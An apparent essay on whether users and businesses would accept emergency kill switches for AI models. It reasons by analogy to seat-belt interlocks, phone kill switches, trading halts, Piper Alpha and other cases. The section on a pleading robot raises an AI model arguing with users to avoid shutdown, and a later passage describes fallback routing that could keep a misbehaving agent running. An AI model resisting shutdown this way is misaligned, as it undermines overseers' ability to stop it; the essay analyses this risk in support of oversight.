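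Campaigners have found it easier to persuade people to back a kill switch when it is presented as part of a story about danger. Engagious (2026) tested messages on AI risk in August and recommends starting with jobs and harm to children, then moving to the Hugging Face break-in and future catastrophes, and only then proposing government measures, including a company kill switch. This approach may well win support for a bill, but it doesn't prepare users to lose a model they work with.

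### The car that would not start

Most American drivers did not wear seat belts in 1973. From August of that year, federal regulators required new cars without automatic restraints to have an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. A sensor detected weight on the passenger seat, so a dog or a heavy bag of groceries could also keep the car from starting.

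The interlock did get more people to wear belts. Robertson (1975), in *Safety Belt Use in Automobiles with Starter-Interlock and Buzzer-Light Reminder Systems*, observed drivers on the road and found that 59% wore belts in 1974 cars with the interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 cars that had only a buzzer and a light. The other 41% were driving unbelted despite the interlock, which drivers could get around by disconnecting it, fastening the belt behind their backs, or unbuckling once the engine was running.

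After receiving many complaints, Congress forbade regulators to require the interlock. President Ford signed the law on 27 October 1974, about 14 months after the requirement took effect. The same law stopped regulators from requiring a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Cars still had to have seat belts, so Congress rejected only the interruption.

Americans later accepted much stronger pressure to buckle up. New York began fining unbelted drivers in 1984, nearly every other state followed, and about 91% of people in front seats now wear belts. Milder devices also survived, including a recurring chime in Ford cars. Williams, Wells and Farmer (2002) found that 76% of drivers wore belts in Fords with the chime, compared with 71% in Fords without it. This 5-point gain is much smaller than the interlock's 31. But if Ford's customers are typical and the number of new cars stays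 the same, the chime will have led more drivers to wear belts than the interlock did after seven model years, because nobody made Ford remove it.

### When ignoring good advice is rational

The drivers who bypassed the seat-belt interlock may have been acting reasonably, since buckling up was a small nuisance on every trip and the chance of a crash on any one trip was tiny. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar argument about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009).

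If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up the damage, the average user loses a tenth of an hour a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

Herley also valued users' time at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. The United States had about 180 million adults online, so an hour of everybody's time was worth about $2.6 billion. If each of them spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, the cost would be about $16 billion a year, which Herley estimated was roughly a hundred times what fraudsters were taking with fake websites. He concluded that users who ignore such advice are often right, and that experts give too much of it because they treat users' time as free.

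His calculation leaves out distress and assumes that the user would otherwise spend the minute on something useful. It works best for common attacks with modest losses and is hard to apply to a disaster that has never happened.

An emergency shutdown takes no daily effort, but the time users lose to it can be expressed in seconds per day, as Herley does. Suppose a model is shut down for two working days once every ten years. Someone who loses all 16 hours of work loses an average of 16 seconds a day over the decade. If only one user in twenty loses that much and the rest lose nothing, the average across all users is 0.8 seconds a day, slightly less than the loss from Herley's imaginary attack. On these numbers, most users have little reason to object, but those who lose all 16 hours have a strong one. For the switch to be worthwhile to them, they would have to expect it to spare them more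 than 16 hours of trouble each decade, and much of the benefit would go to other people.

### Logging in twice

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity after the password, usually a code or a tap on a phone. While it was optional, few people used it. Grzegorz Milka, an engineer at Google, said in January 2018 that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts had it turned on. Twitter reported 2.3% for the second half of 2020.

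Most people who hadn't turned on two-factor login seem never to have made a decision about it, though on Herley's argument they might have decided that the protection wasn't worth the trouble. During 2021 Google turned it on for more than 150 million accounts that already had a phone or backup address set up. There was no revolt, and Google said in February 2022 that break-ins among these accounts had fallen by half. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, made two-factor login compulsory for contributors in stages during 2023, and 95% of those it told to enrol that year did so.

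In *"It's not actually that horrible"*, Colnago and colleagues (2018) studied the introduction of two-factor authentication at Carnegie Mellon University and found that people called it annoying but fairly easy to use. The nuisance stays small because many services ask for the second step mainly when someone logs in from a new device. If Google had asked for a code with every email, the complaints would probably have been closer to those about the interlock.

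### The smartphone kill switch

A smartphone kill switch lets the owner of a stolen phone disable it remotely, which makes it worth less to a thief. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, opposed making the switch compulsory. It argued that hackers could send the command and disable many phones at once, including those of police and defence officials. Critics now make much the same objection to switches for AI. George Gascón, then San Francisco's district attorney, said phone companies had turned down Samsung's offer to install such a switch, and he suspected they did so because they profited from selling theft insurance.

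In a 2014 survey of 1,200 smartphone owners by William Duckworth of Creighton University, 99% said phone companies should let people disable a stolen phone, and 93% said customers should not have to pay extra for it.

Minnesota passed the first state law requiring a kill switch for stolen smartphones in May 2014, and California followed in August. Both laws covered phones made from July 2015. Minnesota required only that the function be available, while California required phones to prompt their owners to enable it during setup, so anyone who didn't want it had to decline. By then the trade group CTIA had announced a voluntary commitment by the main manufacturers and phone companies. Apple later made its version, Activation Lock, part of normal iPhone setup.

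Secure Our Smartphones, a coalition of prosecutors and city officials, reported that iPhone thefts dropped by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the year after Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. Smartphone thefts in London fell by half. Consumer Reports estimated from surveys that thieves took 2.1 million phones in the United States in 2014, down from 3.1 million in 2013.

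The laws cannot have caused these drops directly, because they did not apply until July 2015, though the threat of legislation may have made the companies act sooner. It is also uncertain whether the switch caused them. Other kinds of theft were falling in those years, and the coalition had campaigned for the switch. Its best evidence is a comparison between brands. In the six months after Activation Lock appeared, robberies of iPhones in San Francisco fell by 38% while robberies of Samsung phones, which mostly lacked an equivalent, rose by 12%. A general fall in crime would have reduced both. But the rise in Samsung robberies suggests that some thieves changed targets. The effect may not have lasted, since police in London recorded about 80,000 phone thefts in 2024. Thieves can still sell parts, ship phones abroad, or snatch them while they are unlocked.

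Phone owners had little reason to object to the switch, because it stops a thief from using the phone. The innocent people it mainly affects are recyclers and buyers of second-hand phones, who sometimes end up with a working phone that nobody can unlock. California also addressed the fear that officials would misuse the switch by making government requests to use it subject to the law it had passed after the BART shutdown. With an AI developer's switch, someone other than the user decides when to press it, and that difference probably matters most to users.

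### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. The company wanted to simplify the product and thought most users were getting a better model. Many of GPT-4o's users disagreed. Some had built their work around its behavior, while others missed its warm manner and described its removal as losing a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and later said the company would give plenty of notice before removing it again.

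OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which may have been several hundred thousand people. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, because most people use ChatGPT for free and could no longer choose GPT-4o. Users protested again, but this time the company did not give in.

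Advance notice and six months to get used to newer models may have helped, but an emergency shutdown allows neither. On the other hand, OpenAI was asking people in August to give up a model for the company's own convenience. A company that could point to an attack in progress would have a better excuse.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people too much, and families later sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged delusions or suicide. If a model harms people by influencing them too strongly, some of them may be among the loudest in demanding it back. A developer should therefore not treat the number of complaints as evidence that a shutdown was a mistake.

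### Switching off a robot that objects

People can hesitate to switch off a machine even when they lose nothing by doing so. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 volunteers do tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The volunteers thought they were helping to improve its software. The robot chatted in a friendly way with some of them and kept to the task with others. Afterwards the researchers told each volunteer that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

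The researchers had programmed the robot to tell about half the volunteers that it was afraid of the dark and plead with them not to switch it off. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on, while nearly everyone whose robot stayed silent switched it off. Those who switched off a pleading robot took about twice as long as those with a silent one. Some of the 13 said they felt sorry for the robot, and others said they were afraid of doing something wrong.

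With only 43 people, the true share who would leave the robot on could be anywhere from about a fifth to almost a half. The volunteers also had no reason to switch it off, and nobody was in danger. A trained engineer in a real emergency would probably hesitate less. But an AI model can generate much better arguments than a robot with a few recorded lines, and it can send them to thousands of users at once. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious agents is useful because it doesn't leave the decision to someone who might feel sorry for the agent.

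### What separates acceptance from revolt

The four cases differ in several ways at once, so they can't show exactly how much each difference matters.

| Measure | How often it interrupts | On by default? | Who benefits | Substitute | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Possibly every trip | Yes, with no off setting | Driver and passengers | None | Congress ended the requirement |
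| Smartphone kill switch | Almost never | Yes, unless the owner declines | Owner | Not needed | Little complaint |
| Two-factor login | Mostly on new devices | Yes, after automatic enrolment | User and provider | Other ways to prove identity | Mild annoyance |
| Removal of GPT-4o | Once, for good | No choice at first | Mainly OpenAI | GPT-5 | Company reversed it in about a day |

How often people start their cars best explains their reaction to the interlock. Someone who drives three times a day starts the car about 1,100 times a year. If the sensor was wrong once in 200 starts, the driver would be stuck five or six times a year with no emergency to justify it. People who get that many false alarms stop believing in the danger and look for a way to disconnect the interlock.

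A default helps with people who don't care much either way, which is why it worked so well for two-factor login. It didn't keep the interlock in place, because users cared a great deal. When people can decline a default, those who object most strongly can also opt out instead of appealing to Congress. An emergency switch can't offer this option, because the model would keep running for everyone who objected.

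Drivers hated the interlock even though it protected them. To accept it, they had to believe they would benefit, and few people expect to crash on a routine trip. It would also be hard to persuade users to accept an AI shutdown, because much of the benefit goes to strangers and a successful shutdown leaves little damage for anyone to see.

A substitute helps only if users regard it as one. GPT-5 could do most of what GPT-4o did, but that didn't satisfy people who wanted GPT-4o's company. A business that needs a model to sort invoices can use almost any competent one.

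### Businesses that depend on one model

A business would rarely experience a full emergency shutdown, so its position is closer to that of a phone owner than to that of a driver in 1974. It is worse off in the other respects because it can't decline the switch, the people the switch protects may be on the other side of the country, and it may have no other model ready.

How a business reacts to a shutdown will depend on what it uses the model for. In a two-day shutdown, a law firm whose staff draft letters with a model can write them more slowly, but a start-up that sells a service built on the model has nothing to sell. Firms like the start-up are fewer but have far more to lose. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. So the firms most dependent on a model may have more influence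 over a shutdown law than the much larger public that supports it.

Dependent firms can also put pressure on developers through the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-day shutdown once every ten years would cost a firm $200,000, an average of $20,000 a year. The firm would pay up to $20,000 a year more for a provider that promised never to stop. If a fallback cut the loss from each shutdown to $20,000, that promise would be worth only $2,000 a year. Fallbacks therefore make it less profitable for a developer to compete by making such a promise. Even if a law bound every provider, a firm could still run its own open-weight model.

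Two executives at security companies suggest that businesses might accept a kill switch. Gary Barlet of Illumio warned about the disruption from a sudden shutdown, but also told ITPro that clear rules can make organisations more willing to invest in AI. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks customers would gain controls they could verify instead of relying on vendors' assurances. Both men work for companies that sell security products, and neither offered evidence that customers agree. Their argument is plausible for a firm that knows in advance who can order a shutdown, on what grounds and for how long. A firm that learns of the switch only when its software stops working would be caught unprepared, as GPT-4o's users were in August 2025.

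Barlet and Guccione both advise firms to have an alternative ready, which would probably do more to make users accept shutdowns than any publicity campaign. Regular short drills would also help, since a firm that has been through a five-minute interruption knows whether its alternative works. Weekly drills, or drills lasting hours, would bring back the interlock's problem.

A firm that wants to avoid disruption will set up its software to switch to another model automatically when the first one stops. This is harmless if the first model was the problem. But if the firm's own agent has been given a bad goal or has got into other companies' systems, the switch will keep the agent running on the second model. The firm needs a separate way to stop the agent, and its staff must know not to reconnect it just because customers are complaining.

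## Emergency stops adopted after disasters

Many people who work on safety think governments and companies usually adopt emergency stops only after a disaster. The American seat-belt interlock was an exception. Regulators required it without waiting for any one crash, though drivers later got Congress to end it. If a disaster is usually necessary, supporters of AI kill switches can do little for now except keep a proposal ready.

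The belief that safety measures follow disasters can mean that nobody adopts a measure without a disaster, or that a disaster usually leads to one. Cases from finance, railways, offshore oil and the early internet can help test the first claim. They are much weaker evidence about the second, because people mostly retell the stories of disasters after which somebody acted.

### How a disaster changes policy

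Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that suddenly draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea, defines one as a sudden, fairly rare event whose harm is concentrated in one place or group. The public and policymakers also learn of it at the same time, so officials can't quietly deal with it first.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) examines natural disasters and industrial accidents and finds that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Groups that want change then try to widen the issue, while their opponents try to contain it. Ted Lieu, for example, has presented the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for a new law, while Adam Thierer has played it down. Birkland's *After Disaster* analyses earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, only some of which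 changed policy.

John Kingdon's 1984 theory helps explain the difference. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes its three "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should fix. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals. The politics stream includes elections, lobbying and changes in public mood. A government is most likely to act when all three come together.

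A disaster can make people see a problem and may change the politics, but it does not provide a workable proposal. Kingdon's theory therefore implies that adoption should be quick where experts already had a measure ready.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading on a stock market for a set time when prices fall by a set amount. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many large investors were using a strategy called portfolio insurance, in which they sold more as prices fell, so their selling led to further selling.

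A milder warning had come on 11 September 1986, when the Dow fell by a then-record 87 points and critics blamed computerised trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, studied the fall and concluded that it mainly reflected investors' changed view of the economy. Regulators introduced no market-wide halt.

During the 1987 crash, the SEC's chairman, David Ruder, told reporters that he might at some point discuss a very short trading halt with the New York Stock Exchange. The remark may have made the crash worse by giving investors a reason to sell while they still could. Some economists opposed circuit breakers because the prospect of a halt can prompt this kind of selling, and because a halt stops people from selling when they need to.

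After the stock market crash of October 1987, a presidential task force recommended circuit breakers in January 1988, and the SEC approved them that October. Trading would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. This was cheap and quick to put into effect because the exchanges could already stop trading and only had to agree on when to do it.

The thresholds were set in points, so they became outdated as share prices rose. In 1988 a fall of 250 points was about 12%. When the breakers first halted the market, on 27 October 1997, share prices had more than tripled, but the first threshold had risen only to 350 points, or about 4.5%. Regulators switched to percentages the next year. The $100 million threshold in H.R. 9917 could become outdated in the same way between its yearly reviews.

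In March 2020 the current stock-market circuit breakers, which first act when the S&P 500 falls 7%, halted trading four times for 15 minutes each. Trading resumed in an orderly way, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

Circuit breakers worked much worse in China, which introduced them at the start of 2016. They stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. They closed the market early on 4 January and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after it opened. The design seems to have made the falls worse by prompting investors to sell before the 7% threshold locked them in. Regulators suspended the scheme on the evening of 7 January.

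### Knight Capital and trading kill switches

A trading kill switch cancels one firm's orders and blocks new ones, while everyone else keeps trading. The main American rule on these switches came before the best-known trading disaster, so they were not simply adopted in response to it.

In January 2010 the SEC proposed that brokers check the orders they and their customers send to exchanges. Some brokers had been letting customers trade directly with no checks, and high-speed traders disliked anything that would slow them down. Accidents had already happened, such as the mistaken orders that made Google's shares fall sharply on 30 September 2008. In May 2010, while the proposal was pending, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. This "Flash Crash" probably made it easier for the SEC to adopt the proposal as the market access rule that November, but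 the crash can't explain why the SEC had proposed the rule in January.

Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from July 2011. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large trading firm, lost control of its software. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had left a defective, unused function in the program that sent its orders to the market, and then installed new code incorrectly. When trading opened, some customers' orders triggered the old function, which did not detect when an order had been filled and kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

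Before the market opened, a Knight system sent 97 automated emails that mentioned an error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary for law students, reports that the firm kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault. The technicians made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Knight also had no link between its risk monitor and its order system to stop trading automatically at a set limit.

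If the loss grew evenly, it grew by about $10 million a minute, and stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. Technicians can usually look for the cause after stopping the system, but only if they have a way to stop it and permission to use it.

Unlike an AI developer whose model harms other people, Knight bore most of the loss itself, so it had a strong incentive to stop trading, but it lacked the capability. The SEC found that Knight, in its reviews, had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost.

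Trading firms and exchanges discussed exchange-level switches at an SEC meeting in October 2012, and exchanges introduced them over the following years. The European Union went further by requiring firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every market they use. Trading venues must also have their own switch. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2016, and they took effect on 3 January 2018. But the Commission had proposed the underlying law in October 2011, ten months before Knight's failure, so the failure at most influenced the details.

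Such controls partly worked at Citigroup in London in May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the trader cancelled the rest after the bank had sold $1.4 billion. Cancelling the order prevented an enormous loss, but European share prices still fell briefly, and British regulators later fined the bank about £62 million for its weak controls.

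### Automatic train stopping

Positive train control (PTC) calculates when a train must slow down for a signal or speed limit, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, began urging some form of automatic control after a head-on collision in Connecticut killed four people in 1969. The railways objected to the cost, and their regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, had found by the 1990s that the safety benefits alone would not cover the cost.

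On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Its driver had been sending text messages. Thirty-four days later, President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control (PTC) on many lines. Congress could act quickly because both houses had already passed versions of a rail safety bill. This fits Kingdon's theory, since the proposal was ready and the collision gave Congress a reason to finish it.

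The Federal Railroad Administration (2010) later described the law as a decision that safety warranted PTC despite its cost. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the agency expected PTC to cost $13.2 billion over 20 years with future costs discounted at 3% a year, or $9.5 billion at 7%. These figures covered equipment on locomotives and beside the track, including maintenance. The agency's *Positive Train Control Systems Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Roskind 2009) estimated the safety benefits at $674 million and $440 million at the same rates, about a twentieth of the cost in each case.

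The government then valued each life saved at $6 million, so PTC would have had to prevent 2,200 deaths in 20 years to justify its $13.2 billion cost by lives saved alone. That is equivalent to preventing more than four collisions as deadly as Chatsworth every year. PTC also prevents injuries and damage, and a 2013 GAO report mentioned possible business benefits, but these would have had to be very large to cover the rest of the cost.

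Jerry Ellig of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that tends to favour free markets, blames Congress. He points out that its hearings and committee reports contain no analysis of how large the safety problem was, what else might solve it, or what each solution would cost. The rush after Chatsworth can't fully explain this, because Congress had been working on the bill since 2007.

The law required the railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015. The regulator's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010) set out the detailed requirements. As the deadline approached, most railways were far behind, and several large freight companies warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some dangerous chemicals if it stayed in place. The country depended on those trains, so Congress gave the railways three more years, with the possibility of another two. An AI developer whose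 customers depended on its model could make a similar threat if it missed a deadline for a kill switch.

The railways finished installing positive train control (PTC) in December 2020, 12 years after the law and half a century after the NTSB's first recommendation. In the meantime, derailments in Philadelphia in 2015 and near DuPont, Washington, in 2017 killed 11 people. The NTSB concluded that PTC would have prevented both. The accidents PTC prevents were already rare, so six years of full use is too short to measure how many lives it saves.

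### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Pipelines connected it to two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore, so an emergency stop on one platform could depend on what people did on another. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) describes how, on 6 July 1988, workers tried to restart a pump without knowing that somebody had removed its safety valve. Leaking fuel exploded at about 10 p.m., and 167 people died.

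The first explosion started an oil fire on Piper, while the Tartan and Claymore platforms kept producing. Their oil was supposed to flow to a terminal in Orkney, but Piper's emergency valve on the oil line apparently failed to close tightly. Some of the oil flowed back onto the burning platform and fed a fire that heated the gas pipelines. The first pipeline burst at about 10:20 p.m., and after that Piper could not be saved. Tartan began shutting down its oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11:00.

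Many accounts say the other platforms took so long to stop because stopping was too expensive. The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* (2013) argues that anyone who ordered a stop would have expected the lost production to end their career. *Piper Alpha*, on the training site Human Factors 101, reports that the crews did not feel able to stop without instructions from shore, even though they could see the fire.

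The public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, did not find that fear of the cost explained the delay. The explosion had cut off communications, so Piper's crew couldn't tell the neighbouring platforms what was happening. Cullen also had the impression that the senior staff on those platforms had never prepared for such an emergency. Both explanations may be partly right, since people who lack information and training are more likely to wait for their bosses.

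The cost of stopping was modest compared with the disaster's estimated cost of £2 billion. At its peak in 1979, Piper produced oil worth about $5 million a day, according to a talk published by the National Academies Press. Stopping a platform of that size for a day would delay those sales, but the owner could recover most of them later because the oil would still be in the ground.

Macleod and Richardson conclude that closing the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference. They say that releasing the pressure in the gas lines from the other platforms almost certainly would not have, because it would have taken too long. To prevent the first gas line from bursting, the other platforms would have had to shut off their oil within 20 minutes, without knowing how bad the fire was.

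Piper's owner, Occidental, had received warnings. Cullen said at a 2018 conference that reports had described such a fire as "almost impossible to fight", according to the Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. Managers had rejected fireproofing the structure and installing isolation valves on the seabed, calling both impractical.

#### The valves that Britain required

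The British government made its first new rule within a year of the Piper Alpha disaster, before Cullen reported in November 1990. *The Offshore Installations (Emergency Pipe-line Valve) Regulations 1989* (1989) required a shutdown valve in every riser, the pipe connecting a platform to the seabed pipeline. Hansard (1989) records that the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told Parliament he had consulted employers and trade unions.

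The rule was unusually specific about how the valves had to work:

- A signal holds the valve open, and if the signal fails, the valve closes by itself.
- Somebody standing beside the valve can close it, and so can the platform's automatic emergency system.
- The owner inspects the valve at least every three months and tests a partial closure at least every six. Between two and four months after each partial test, the emergency system has to close the valve completely.
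- After an emergency closure, the manager tells the connected platforms, and may not reopen the valve without establishing the cause and consulting them.

The first requirement addresses the main problem on the night of the disaster, because a valve that closes when it loses its signal doesn't need a message from a burning control room. Petrie's proposed chips, which stop when nobody renews their licence, use the same principle. The testing requirement has no equivalent in H.R. 9917.

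New pipelines had to comply from the start and existing ones by 31 December 1990. Twelve days before that deadline, a minister told the House of Commons that companies had fitted more than 134 valves (Hansard, 1990). They had requested temporary exemptions for 53 others. The government agreed to 25 and refused four, and the companies withdrew the remaining 24. Platforms with exemptions had to take precautions such as running their pipelines at lower pressure. The government could be fairly flexible because these platforms already had emergency valves, though not in the best place.

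Seabed valves would have been safer because an explosion on the platform couldn't reach them. Frank Doran, a member of Parliament from Aberdeen, asked for them eight days after the disaster, and officials replied about a month later that they intended to legislate. In 1990 he complained that the government had weakened this commitment. Hansard's *Offshore installations* records that Cullen had by then recommended against requiring seabed valves immediately. He wanted each operator to show, in a formal safety case, that it had dealt with the danger from its pipelines. This was one of 106 recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990).

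The effect of the valves is hard to separate from that of the other changes. Britain has had no platform disaster on Piper's scale since, but such disasters were rare before. The law requires the valves, but companies have not always maintained them well. In 2006 and 2007, less than 20 years after 167 people died on Piper, inspectors found that companies typically managed testing and records fairly poorly, according to HSE's *Pipeline Riser emergency shut down valves*, a notice from Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Investigations into the immediate and underlying causes of failures* counted about 180 cases in which a valve had failed in a test or in real use. Some failures are expected, since tests are meant to find faults, and the failure rate can't be calculated without the number of tests.

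### The Morris worm and CERT

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet. It often infected the same machine so many times that the machine could do nothing else. A common estimate, close to a guess, is that it reached 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers. Estimates of the damage ran from $100,000 to $10 million.

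This danger was already known. Researchers at Xerox had described in 1982 how one of their experimental worms got out of control, and in December 1987 a Christmas greeting that forwarded itself had clogged IBM's internal network.

Many administrators protected their machines from the Morris worm by disconnecting them, but this also cut them off from the people working out how to remove it. A friend of Morris's sent an anonymous message explaining how to block the worm. It arrived too late to help much, partly because other computers on its route had shut down or disconnected. Anyone who plans to stop an AI agent by cutting network links needs another way to reach the people working on a fix.

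Within about a month, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT collected reports of attacks, found experts who understood them, and advised everyone else on what to do. It met little resistance because it couldn't give anyone orders and DARPA could pay for a small office without a new law from Congress.

Many countries set up similar response teams, which suggests that people found them useful, though nobody has a good measure of how much damage they prevent. The teams are too slow for the fastest attacks, so they don't replace a mechanism that stops a system automatically. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected about 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, before most experts knew it existed.

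### The year-2000 repairs

Governments and companies spent far more on preparing computers for the year 2000 than on any of these measures, and they did so without waiting for a disaster. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculated ages, debts or delivery dates. Programmers had been warning of this since the 1970s, but most organisations started repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending at about $100 billion.

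Some small failures occurred before 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued its till supplier because the tills crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. Cases like this helped persuade managers that the fault was real, but they were far less serious than Chatsworth or Piper Alpha.

Delay was hard to defend because everybody knew these programs would fail at the end of the century, and Congress couldn't postpone that date as it could the railways' deadline. A manager who puts off preparing for an emergency with no known date, by contrast, will probably retire before it happens. Programmers could also set a computer's clock forward and see what broke, so nobody had to rely on experts' opinions. Each company was mostly protecting its own business, and the repairs didn't take a service away from its customers.

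Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated more than 150 pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Countries that did much less to prepare for the millennium bug, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems, and sceptics conclude that the United States and Britain overspent. But the countries that did less also relied less on computers, and they benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired. The important repairs were probably worth making, but some of the later checking may have been wasteful.

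This success also makes it harder to win public support for prevention, because many people took the lack of disasters as proof that the danger had been a hoax. A company that shuts down an AI model early enough to prevent an attack should expect the same reaction.

An AI emergency has no set date, but regular drills could show a company's managers faults before they do any damage, much as setting a computer's clock forward can reveal date-related faults. A legal deadline would be a weaker substitute for a set date, since legislators can extend it.

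### How quickly each measure came into use

The table counts from the incident to the rule, or to the decision to act, and then to full use.

| Measure | Earlier warning | Incident | Time to rule, then to full use | Cost | Who resisted | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Record points fall, 1986 | Crash of October 1987 | 1 year, then almost none | Small | Some economists | Orderly halts in 2020, but more panic in China in 2016 |
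| EU trading kill switches | Mistaken orders, 2008; Flash Crash, 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 | 4 years, then 18 months | No clear total | High-speed traders disliked earlier checks | Limited Citigroup's error in 2022 |
| Positive train control | Collision of 1969 | Chatsworth, 2008 | 34 days, then 12 years | $9.5–13.2 billion over 20 years | Railways | Too early to measure |
| Pipeline shutdown valves | Reports to Occidental's managers | Piper Alpha, 1988 | 11 months, then 18 months, with some exemptions | No clear total | Operators seeking exemptions | Unclear; about 180 valve failures |
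| CERT | Worms of 1982 and 1987 | Morris worm, 1988 | About a month | Small | Almost nobody | Widely copied, but too slow for fast worms |
| Year-2000 repairs | Programmers, from the 1970s | None on a large scale | Finished by the end of 1999 | About $100 billion in the US | Managers who put it off | Few failures, perhaps at too high a price |

Circuit breakers, train control, pipeline valves and CERT all had official approval within about a year of the disasters that prompted them. How long they took to be fully in use depended much more on how much equipment people had to install. An exchange could introduce a circuit breaker by changing a rule, while train control required railways to equip about 57,500 miles of track and thousands of locomotives. A kill switch for models on a developer's own servers would be closer to the circuit breaker, and switches inside chips would be closer to train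 control.

People had warning of the danger years before they adopted each of these measures, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. At Piper Alpha and on the railways, they had considered a remedy and decided that it was too expensive or impractical.

### What a list of successes leaves out

These cases can make disasters look more effective at producing safety rules than they are. Suppose an industry has 40 serious accidents, four of which each lead its regulator to require an emergency stop, and the regulator requires a fifth stop without any accident. Someone who looks only at the five requirements will see that 80% of them followed an accident and may conclude that accidents produce safety rules, even though only 10% of the accidents did.

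A list of adopted measures has a selection problem because it leaves out every incident after which nobody adopted one. Birkland's work avoids most of this problem by starting from the events. Birkland and Schwaeble add in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas, so a success rate from oil or railways might not apply to AI anyway.

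Timing can also mislead, since people tend to pick circuit breakers, train control, pipeline valves and CERT for such lists because each followed a disaster. If serious accidents happen at random, once every three years on average, a rule adopted on an arbitrary date has about a 28% chance of falling within a year after one. The chance that four unrelated rules would all do so is only about 0.6%, which would be strong evidence against coincidence if somebody had picked the four rules at random.

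Looking only at stops adopted after disasters also leaves out measures that people adopted early and quietly. Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, had emergency shutdown rods before it first ran in December 1942, so no reactor accident had prompted them. One rod hung from a rope, and a physicist stood ready with an axe to cut it. The builders understood the danger, would have been among the first victims of an accident, and had no customers who would object if they stopped the reactor. The smartphone kill switch followed years of ordinary thefts rather than a single disaster.

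So emergency stops can be adopted without a disaster, although a disaster can speed up adoption when a proposal is ready. To find out how often disasters lead to a rule, a researcher would have to list the incidents before looking up what followed each one. That list should include the break-in at Hugging Face, which no mandate has followed so far.

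## Incidents that produced proposals but no mandate

American legislators have twice tried to create an emergency power to shut down computer systems that most of the country uses. The first attempt, in 2010 and 2011, concerned the internet, and the second concerns frontier AI. An incident drew worldwide attention to the subject each time, but neither attempt had produced a law by early December 2026.

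### The internet bill of 2010

On 10 June 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced S. 3480, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, to protect power grids, banks and telephone networks from cyberattacks. No American disaster had prompted the bill, although Google had announced in January that hackers in China had broken into its systems.

The emergency power would have worked in four steps:

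1. The Department of Homeland Security lists the systems whose failure could cause a regional or national catastrophe.
2. If an attack on them is under way or imminent, the President declares a national cyber emergency.
3. The head of a new cybersecurity centre orders the owners to take emergency measures, choosing the least disruptive ones that would work.
4. The measures lapse after 30 days unless the President renews them. A committee amendment required Congress's approval to continue beyond 120 days.

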